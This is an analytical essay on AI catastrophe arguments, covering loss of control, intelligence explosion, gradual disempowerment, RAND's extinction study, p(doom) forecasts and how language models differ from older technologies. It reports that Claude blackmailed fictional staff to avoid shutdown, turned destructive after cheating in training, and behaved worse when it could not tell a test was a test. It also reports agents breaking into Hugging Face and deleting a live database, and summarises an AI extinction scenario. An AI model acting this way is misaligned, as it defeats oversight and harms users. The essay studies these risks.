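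Amodei challenges the second half much harder, although he also fears losing control. He thinks people who argue as Yudkowsky and Soares do mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model has one coherent goal and works out everything else from it. But Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from their initial training text, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. A model with the persona of a conscientious employee might finish its task without ever considering whether more power would help.

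But Amodei does not find this entirely comforting, because a persona can also be paranoid or violent. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or read about animal rights and conclude that humanity deserves to die. Models also behave more coherently as they take on longer tasks. He expects some of their strange behaviours to be persistent and destructive. He thinks the risk is real, but not that it is inevitable or that theory alone shows it to be probable. He claims less than Yudkowsky and Soares do, so his argument is easier to defend.

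This argument also has some experimental support. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and models from other leading companies often did the same. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training exercises that made cheating possible. Once it had cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks the model had come to see itself as a bad person. When the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, the other destructive behaviour stopped.

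Some critics call such experiments entrapment, since the researchers build a situation that invites bad behaviour and then report finding it. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used exercises from Claude's real training. His answer is convincing for the cheating experiment, which is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody chose, but less so for the blackmail experiment, where the evidence of resistance to correction comes from an invented office. Changing one instruction was enough to fix the cheating, but the researchers first had to notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with a superintelligence, researchers may notice the problem too late.

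Amodei doubts that other AI systems could restrain one that misbehaves, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may therefore fail in similar ways. Tests before release cannot settle whether a model will misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and when researchers altered the internal workings of a model so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. The claims about superintelligence itself cannot be tested until somebody builds one.

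### AI that builds better AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. El Louadi traces both Yudkowsky and Soares's book and a well-known 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", back to this reasoning.

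The current version does not have to wait for a machine that surpasses people at everything.

1. Models already do part of the work of AI research.
2. Better models do more of it, so companies build each generation faster than the last.
3. People still need time to test a model and understand its faults.
4. Unless someone slows the process, companies will eventually build models faster than people can check them.

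In early 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work substantially by writing much of its code. He thought models might be only one or two years from building their successors by themselves.

The simplest objection is that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, which the computer scientist Cal Newport says of both OpenAI and Anthropic in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. It is fair to say that no theory explains how to make one, but developers also had no theory of how to write a program that could hold a conversation. They trained bigger networks on more text and the ability appeared. When Amodei wrote his essay, models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and within a year they had proved famous conjectures. The lack of a theory is therefore a poor reason to think superintelligence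 impossible, though past success does not guarantee that the same methods will produce it.

Pinker has a more interesting objection, which Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that extends from animals through people to a superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will pass human beings at some point. He also points out that Pinker has doubted further progress since about the time of GPT-2. Pinker admits that he underestimated language models.

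This addresses the part about a single quantity but not the part about experiments, which take time. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go to support their claim that AI can quickly surpass people. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer. Researchers testing a drug have to wait to see how patients respond, and those testing a new way to train a large model have to wait for the training to finish.

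How much this matters depends on the slowest part of the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers spend 80 per cent of an AI project's time thinking and programming and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. A model that did all the thinking and programming instantly would make the project five times faster. To speed it up further, the model would have to cut the waiting as well, perhaps by designing smaller experiments. An intelligence explosion would require every slow step to shrink repeatedly.

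Oversight could fail long before that. If development moved five times faster, a safety team that used to have a year to study each new model would have about ten weeks. Amodei and other insiders have described this acceleration from experience, though there is no public evidence yet that the gains compound without human direction. A company could also wait for its safety team to finish, so the conclusion rests partly on a guess that competition would discourage waiting.

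### Influence that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a weapon, a rebellion or an intelligence explosion.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, for instance as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in almost all of these roles.
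3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, including those that would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will pay less attention to what people want, and people will have less power to correct them.

Losses in one area would worsen losses in the others. A company that needed no workers could still spend its profits on lobbying, and a government funded by taxes on such companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could happen without any AI system trying to seize power, and that it could become irreversible.

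Amodei gives a political example of the dependence in the first premise. Dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people will be. Machines that obeyed every order would remove those limits. In his example someone intends harm, but the distinctive claim of Kulveit and colleagues is that humanity could be disempowered even if no one did.

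The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic disruption and lost trust, until society is so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, the dispute between those who worry about extinction and those who worry about present harms is partly mistaken, because enough present harms could together cause an existential catastrophe.

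The history of automation is evidence against these arguments, because it suggests that people may not need to be economically useful to keep control. Before industrialisation, most people worked on the land. In rich countries only a few per cent do now, and the descendants of those farm workers have more political power than their ancestors had. Pensioners also do little paid work but have great influence over governments, because they vote and own property.

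A defender would say that the displaced farm workers found jobs in factories and offices that needed them, whereas a machine able to do nearly everything could do the new jobs too. Pensioners depend on laws that other people uphold. Some oil states are a partial parallel. Their rulers can pay for the government without taxing citizens, and many of these states are undemocratic. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is a democracy, so the link is far from automatic, and a country that has strong institutions before AI arrives may keep them.

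Employment statistics can show how far AI is replacing workers, but there is no comparable test of the claim that people who lose their economic role to AI will then lose their political influence. A prediction of slow decline is also harder to refute than a prediction of disaster by a certain date, because almost any bad news can be taken as confirmation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the process, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy, which would at least make their prediction easier to test.

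### The search for a way to kill everyone

None of these arguments includes an account of how the last human would die. The science writer Philip Ball, like Marcus, thinks this is a serious weakness. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complains that when CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. He adds that OpenAI's staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* quotes Coxon's admission that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

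Ball is right that a break-in at one company falls far short of extinction. The off switch is less reassuring, because arguments about loss of control concern future systems that would be better at avoiding detection.

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic writing for Zeteo, says that an AI turning on its creators sounds like the plot of a blockbuster science-fiction film, and that the industry may not be the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. The resemblance to fiction helps explain why the idea spreads so easily, but it is a weaker reason to think the idea false, since submarines and Moon landings were once science fiction too. If Amodei is right that models can pick up bad behaviour from stories about rebellious machines, such films might even add to the risk.

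One of the two endings of "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes step by step how an AI could destroy humanity. Pinker (2026) quotes this ending in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In it, an AI that people trust first covers plains and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors. The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, but readers can ask whether the AI's plan would work.

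RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, investigated the same sort of question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed and led the project, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

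The researchers considered nuclear war the least likely way for an AI to kill all of humanity. Nine countries together have just over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. The researchers also judged that existing safeguards on nuclear command would stop an AI from causing a launch. Gulf News notes that they limited this judgment to the present, because governments might give AI a role in nuclear decisions or an AI might break into the systems.

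A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer's team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether it was likely.

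On climate, they concluded that carbon dioxide alone would not be enough to wipe out humanity, since people could move towards the poles. Other industrial gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, called this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the hypothesis. But somebody would have to make that much gas without international monitors noticing, and the authors found it unclear what AI would contribute.

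The team concluded that an AI would need four things to use any of the three methods: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, possibly by accident. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He would prefer fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, which would help whether or not AI was the threat.

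The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It asked why a system much cleverer than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had considered. It also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of its population of 9 million. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it needed to kill everyone else.

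The Rotterdam example leaves out the German army, which was already in the country. An AI would first have to acquire something equally frightening. The appeal to unknown methods can't be refuted, which is a reason to give it limited weight, and one reader commenting on the article asked for a single concrete example. But RAND tested for a more extreme outcome than most people fear, since its test would count even a world permanently controlled by machines as a success for humanity.

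RAND's requirement that the AI must aim at extinction also applies poorly to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The requirement follows from the methods the team examined, such as secretly making hundreds of megatons of exotic gas, which an AI could not do by accident. A machine that covered the farmland with solar panels would starve people without aiming to kill them. RAND did not examine that case, so its study is more informative about deliberate extermination than about deaths caused as a side effect of an AI's other goals.

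### Seven steps at 50 per cent

Most sceptics of these scenarios, including RAND's team, rely at some point on the number of things that have to go right. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, does the sum for an unskilled person trying to make a biological weapon. If the work has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and every one has to succeed, the chance of completing them all is

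0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0078, or about 0.8 per cent.

Nobody has measured the 50 per cent figure, which is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why helping with one step may achieve much less than helping with all of them. If a model makes the planning certain to succeed and changes nothing else, the overall chance of success rises only to 1.6 per cent. Olvera thinks this is close to the real situation, because most of the difficult steps depend on laboratory skills that people learn through hands-on practice. If a model instead raised every step from 50 to 70 per cent, the overall chance would be 8.2 per cent, ten times the original.

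The answer also depends on the number of attempts. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0078)ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at 89 attempts. On Olvera's figures a single attempt would almost certainly fail, so Amodei's remark that a motive only has to materialise once requires either many attempts or much better odds. Failed attempts may bring the police, and if everyone gets stuck at the same step, a hundred attempts are little better than one. Retrying individual steps is more effective than repeating the whole attempt. Someone who can try each of the seven steps three times has an 87.5 per cent chance at each, and a 39 per cent chance overall. This depends on whether the person can tell that a step has failed, and Olvera says that in biology the failure often shows up several steps later.

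Multiplying 50 per cent by itself also assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. Suppose half of all groups are competent and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are incompetent and succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 50 per cent. But a competent group completes all seven steps 48 per cent of the time, so the chance for a group picked at random is about 24 per cent. The four abilities on RAND's list may be linked in this way. An AI able to deceive the staff of a chemical plant may well be able to take over its computers too, so multiplying the separate probabilities could give too low a figure. Links between steps can also make success less likely. Olvera mentions that a genetic change that helps a pathogen spread may make it less deadly.

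Finally, there may be several routes to the same end. Ten independent routes with a 0.8 per cent chance each give a combined chance of about 7.7 per cent. RAND acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, and that a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. That would make the pathogen easier to develop, but the AI would also have to get control of nuclear weapons.

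## Whether language models differ in kind from earlier technologies

Nuclear weapons, pandemics, fraud and propaganda all threatened people before language models existed. A language model might still be a distinct danger, but people use "distinct" in three senses. The model might cause a new type of harm, it might make an old harm much cheaper to cause or more common, or people might have given an old harm a new name.

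A language model might cause an old harm under a new name, make an old harm more common, or cause a new type of harm, and each calls for a different response. Existing laws probably cover an old harm with a new name. If an old harm becomes ten times as common, the laws may still be adequate, but the police and banks may need more staff. A new type of harm may fall outside the law altogether. Fraud laws, for instance, generally require that somebody meant to deceive, and if an AI agent misled a customer, perhaps nobody meant to.

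Blackmail with faked images is hard to classify as either a new harm or an old one. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that the underlying problem, deceiving people to coerce them, is neither new nor ethically puzzling. That is right about the ethics, but the technology has made far more people potential victims. Blackmailers used to need a real compromising photograph, and most people had never posed for one. They can now fake one from an ordinary holiday photo.

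A harm doesn't have to be new to be serious. Car crashes are an old harm, and they kill more than a million people a year. A language model can similarly add a lot of risk even if the harm existed before it.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that "AI" can refer to methods, single models, products, data centres or machines nobody has built, and that a claim that is true of one may be false of another. The comparison below covers only language models, used as chatbots or as agents.

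### Six properties compared

| Property | Printing press | Search engine | Social media | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per message | Cheap to copy, costly to write | Finds text but doesn't write it | Almost free to send, but someone has to write it | Almost free to write |
| Fit to one person | Same text for every reader | Selects pages for the user | Selects posts for the user | Writes a new reply to each message |
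| Breadth of skill | None of its own | Finds pages on any subject | Ranks and recommends | Does many kinds of task, unevenly |
| Ability to act | None | Ranks pages | Promotes and removes posts | Can run programs and spend money, as an agent |
| Human-like manner | None | Little | Mostly real people | Converses like a person |
| Concentration | Many printers | One dominant company | A few companies | A few models |

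Printing made copying cheap and the internet made sending almost free, but until recently a person had to write each message. Language models can now do that writing. Evidence that this matters would be a rise in the number of victims, with the largest rise in crimes where writing had been most of the work, such as romance scams that take weeks of correspondence. A rise in the number of messages alone would be much weaker evidence, because a bank's fraud checks might stop the extra attempts.

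Search engines and social networks tailor what they show by selecting from what people have made. A language model composes something new for one person and adjusts it after every answer, which previously only another person could do. Experimenters can test whether this matters by giving one group a model that has information about them and another group the same model without it, as some have done for persuasion. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a psychiatry paper, proposes a possibly new mechanism in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases reinforce each other, so that a false belief grows firmer with each exchange. Simulations of this loop show that the idea is coherent, but not how often it happens to patients. The mechanism has a human precedent, since *folie à deux* is an old name for a delusion shared by two people.

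Unlike narrower tools, language models have a broad but uneven range of skills, and people are bad at allowing for the unevenness. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading models could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe users who catch a model's mistakes in their own field but still trust it in others. Evidence that this breadth also makes misuse easier would be a crime in which one person did what used to take a team of specialists.

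Software has acted without human approval before. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread through thousands of computers, much faster than he had intended. But the program could only repeat steps that Morris had written, while an agent chooses its own. This difference matters because agents have taken harmful steps that nobody requested and no programmer wrote, as in the break-in at Hugging Face and the Replit agent's deletion of a user's live database. The ability to act is therefore the property that is most plausibly new.

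Chatbots have had a human-like manner since ELIZA in 1966. Early ones soon revealed that they were machines by misunderstanding users, but current ones can hold a coherent conversation for hours. Researchers could measure the effect of the manner alone by presenting the same information as a chat and as a plain page, then comparing how much people believed it.

Finally, a few models serve hundreds of millions of people, so a fault in ChatGPT can appear everywhere on the same day. By contrast, when a London edition of the Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery in 1631, the mistake affected only about 1,000 copies. Asking a second model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. If the same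 flaw causes all their errors, the figure is 10 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of the same two answers. This similarity is harmless in metaphors, but it would be harmful if every company's model gave the same wrong medical advice. However, a company can also correct a fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

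### Mastery of language, or fluency without understanding

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that language models differ from every earlier technology because they can use language. In an essay for The Economist in April 2023, he wrote that laws, money and religions all consist of stories that people tell one another. A machine could therefore change any institution if it told stories better than most people, especially if it also formed close relationships with its users. In his 2024 book *Nexus* he adds that a printing press could not decide what to print, though he blames the press for spreading the manuals that encouraged Europe's witch hunts.

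He is right that no printing press ever wrote a sentence. But money depends on central banks, courts and tax offices as well as on stories, and a model can write a brilliant essay about money without affecting any of those institutions. His argument would be stronger if a religion or political movement that a model had invented won a large following without human promoters.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, argues that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. It also argues that readers can't help looking for an intention behind fluent text, so they will trust statements that nobody meant and absorb prejudices from the training data. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated his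 "good morning" as "attack them", and the translation was fluent enough that nothing in it suggested a mistake.

The claim about meaning has held up poorly. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help from someone facing a bear with only a few sticks, and its replies were useless. Current models handle such questions easily. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the moves the network predicted changed to match. Models have since proved famous conjectures, which takes more than plausible wording. Defenders can reply that the argument concerned systems trained only on text, whereas today's models also learn from images and from whether their programs work. The argument would then survive, but it would not apply to most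 current models.

Whether or not language models understand anything, they can mislead readers. They still present falsehoods fluently, and greater accuracy may make the remaining errors harder to catch because people stop checking.

### The case that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for continuity. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, not something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

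Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work and rules. Better models directly speed up only the early stages, and the later ones can be slow. American factories took roughly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners at first put one large motor where the steam engine had stood. Productivity rose when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too. They think this would be true even if AI improved itself, because improving a model's design cannot remove obstacles outside the model, such as regulations.

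*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) supports this with figures on use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. According to the guide, AI nevertheless seems to be arriving fast because a new feature reaches every user at once, and each of them has to decide whether to use it. Families got the internet more gradually in the 1990s, as prices fell.

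Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is out of date. They argued that ChatGPT's first 100 million users were mostly curious early adopters and that growth then slowed, with about 200 million users a year later. But growth sped up again. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and by late 2026 there were 1.2 billion. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although probably fewer than one person in ten uses it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. None of these figures measures how deeply people depend on AI, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's main point.

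Capabilities have grown even faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, begins his list of milestones with a model passing a bar exam in March 2023. By July 2025 models were achieving gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since found previously unknown flaws in software. Narayanan and Kapoor say such progress does not count against their view, which is about effects. This is consistent, but it makes their view harder to test. They have also made two predictions that are easier to test. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

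Their position has also shifted. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving systems. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and announced an organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote on open-ended questions. This is some evidence that agents could not yet do AI research unaided, but it comes from very few cases.

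Some of the dispute is about what "normal" means. *ai is not normal technology* objects that AI could affect the world gradually and still be unlike any past technology. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk remarked that something on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that require many organisations to change, such as mass unemployment. A fraudster can use a language model without any such change. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

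### Radio addicts and other technology panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios in the United States had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. The psychologist Amy Orben tells this story in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) because later fears about television, video games and smartphones were so similar. A new technology alarms the public, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again from nothing. Before they finish, a newer technology has replaced the one they are studying.

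*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* goes back further, to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful. The paper finds that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

This history is a good reason to distrust the feeling that the latest technology is uniquely harmful, but it is weak evidence that any particular fear is false. People remember mistaken alarms as panics but no longer think of correct ones, such as the warnings about leaded petrol, as alarms. The argument over social media is still unresolved. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Narayanan, Orben and colleagues, 2025) calls the research on social media's effects inconclusive. Observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or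 no effects. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* argues that the harm is real and cites a 2025 survey in which 44 per cent of American parents named social media as the worst influence on teenagers' mental health. The survey is better evidence of worry than of harm, since many parents in 1941 might have said the same of radio.

The old panics were mostly about children's leisure, attention and morals. They are useful precedents for fears about companion chatbots and homework, but hardly relevant to fears about biological weapons or agents that break into computers. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the alarm of people like Hinton and Hubinger, who have worked on AI for years. Luccioni and LaCroix call the AI panic "inverted" because the companies that make the technology give the loudest warnings. They see these warnings as marketing, but people inside those companies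 would also be the first to worry if the danger were real.

Orben does not conclude that fears about technology are baseless. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias have since argued that research is too slow for products that change every week and adapt to each user. They want public registers of harm, and they want researchers to start testing safeguards before cause and effect are fully proven.

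### The chatbot as a choice

Some of the properties in the table come from how companies package a model. Ghosh and colleagues point out that AI systems that predict weather or protein shapes do not converse, and that a language model does not have to either. A search engine shows several sources to compare, and a spreadsheet shows the formulas behind its totals. A chatbot combines everything into one confidently worded answer and often suggests what to ask next instead of inviting disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues think that people who get used to this gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves, but acknowledge that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects.

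They would like more tools built for particular tasks, with controls that let users see how the output changes. One example is Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. Chatbots could also give several answers to a debatable question.

Their argument is convincing for chatbots' single answers and human-like manner, which designers could change without weakening the model. It is less convincing for some other harms they blame on chatbots. Websites that turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude need no conversation, and a data centre uses water whether its customers type sentences or move sliders. Ghosh and colleagues also accept that conversation helps some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. Replacing conversation would not always make AI safer. Agents depend on it less than chatbots do, and when an agent doesn't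 show anyone its work, nobody can notice a mistake before the agent acts.

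## Probability estimates, forecasts and the motives of those who warn

People who fear an AI catastrophe often estimate its likelihood as a percentage, called their p(doom). Axios collected several of these estimates in September 2026, including those of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) dates Musk's figure earlier, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) does the same for Amodei's. Hinton repeated his estimate in a Guardian interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarised in Chinese. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes a newer estimate from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

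| Who | When | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | Doom, with no deadline given |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | By June 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroying the world |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | About 20% | Within a year, misaligned AI stops people living normally |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction within a few decades |
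| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | Reported September 2026 | None | Doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

### Different outcomes and deadlines

These figures are hard to compare because they describe different events. Amodei gave his when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Things could go "really, really badly" without anyone dying, for instance if a dictator used AI to stay in power permanently. Shlegeris's figure looks more alarming than Hubinger's because it covers only one year, but it includes collateral damage such as major wars, which most people might survive.

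A forecast's deadline matters as much as the outcome it predicts. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent in every decade, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so two people with the same view could quote very different numbers. Deadlines also change when forecasts are repeated, as when The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) shortened Hubinger's from ten years to four.

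The same article quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on two studies. In one, nine expert forecasters put the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. In the other, 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Véliz suspects that the superforecasters are closer, but takes the spread as a sign that "we are clueless". The difference between extinction and the death of most of humanity explains only some of the gap, because the superforecasters also gave just a 2.1 per cent chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity, a much less extreme outcome than the first group considered. The rest must come from the first study's longer period or from real disagreement.

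A forecast can also depend on an unstated assumption about how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI became no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

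### What a probability means without a precedent

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate comes from counting similar cases, as when an insurer works out how often young drivers crash. A deductive estimate comes from a theory, as when an astronomer calculates from an asteroid's orbit whether it might hit the Earth. AI has never caused an extinction, and no theory predicts when it would, so p(doom) figures are the third kind, subjective estimates, which express how confident somebody is.

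A subjective estimate still has a meaning. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Researchers can check people who make many such estimates, because about a tenth of the events to which a good forecaster gives 10 per cent should happen. Extinction would happen only once, and nobody would be left to record it. Survival would be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by 2036 at 1 per cent gives survival a 99 per cent chance, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent gives survival a 90 per cent chance, so survival would favour the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

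Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yet when the BBC asked him about Hubinger's figure in September 2026, he called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1 per cent "very foolish", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. It is odd to rule out 1 per cent if nobody knows how to make an estimate. A month later he explained to The Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of overturning.

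The car comparison is a good reason to take a 10 per cent risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10 per cent. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research. Hinton largely concedes the point by describing such figures as guesses.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, told the Los Angeles Times that these predictions are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. His team therefore studied scenarios instead. Scenarios also help in deciding what to do, whereas a government that believed in a 10 per cent risk would still not know whether to spend its money on vaccines or alignment research. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, draws a parallel with a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing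 power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops.

Forecasts that define the event and set a date can be publicly shown to be wrong, particularly when they include smaller disasters that people can observe, so "prophecies" is too harsh a word for them. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. A good record on small disasters would be only modest evidence about extinction, though. Seismologists know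 how the frequency of small earthquakes relates to that of large ones, but nobody knows the corresponding relationship for AI disasters.

### Ten per cent, 241 times

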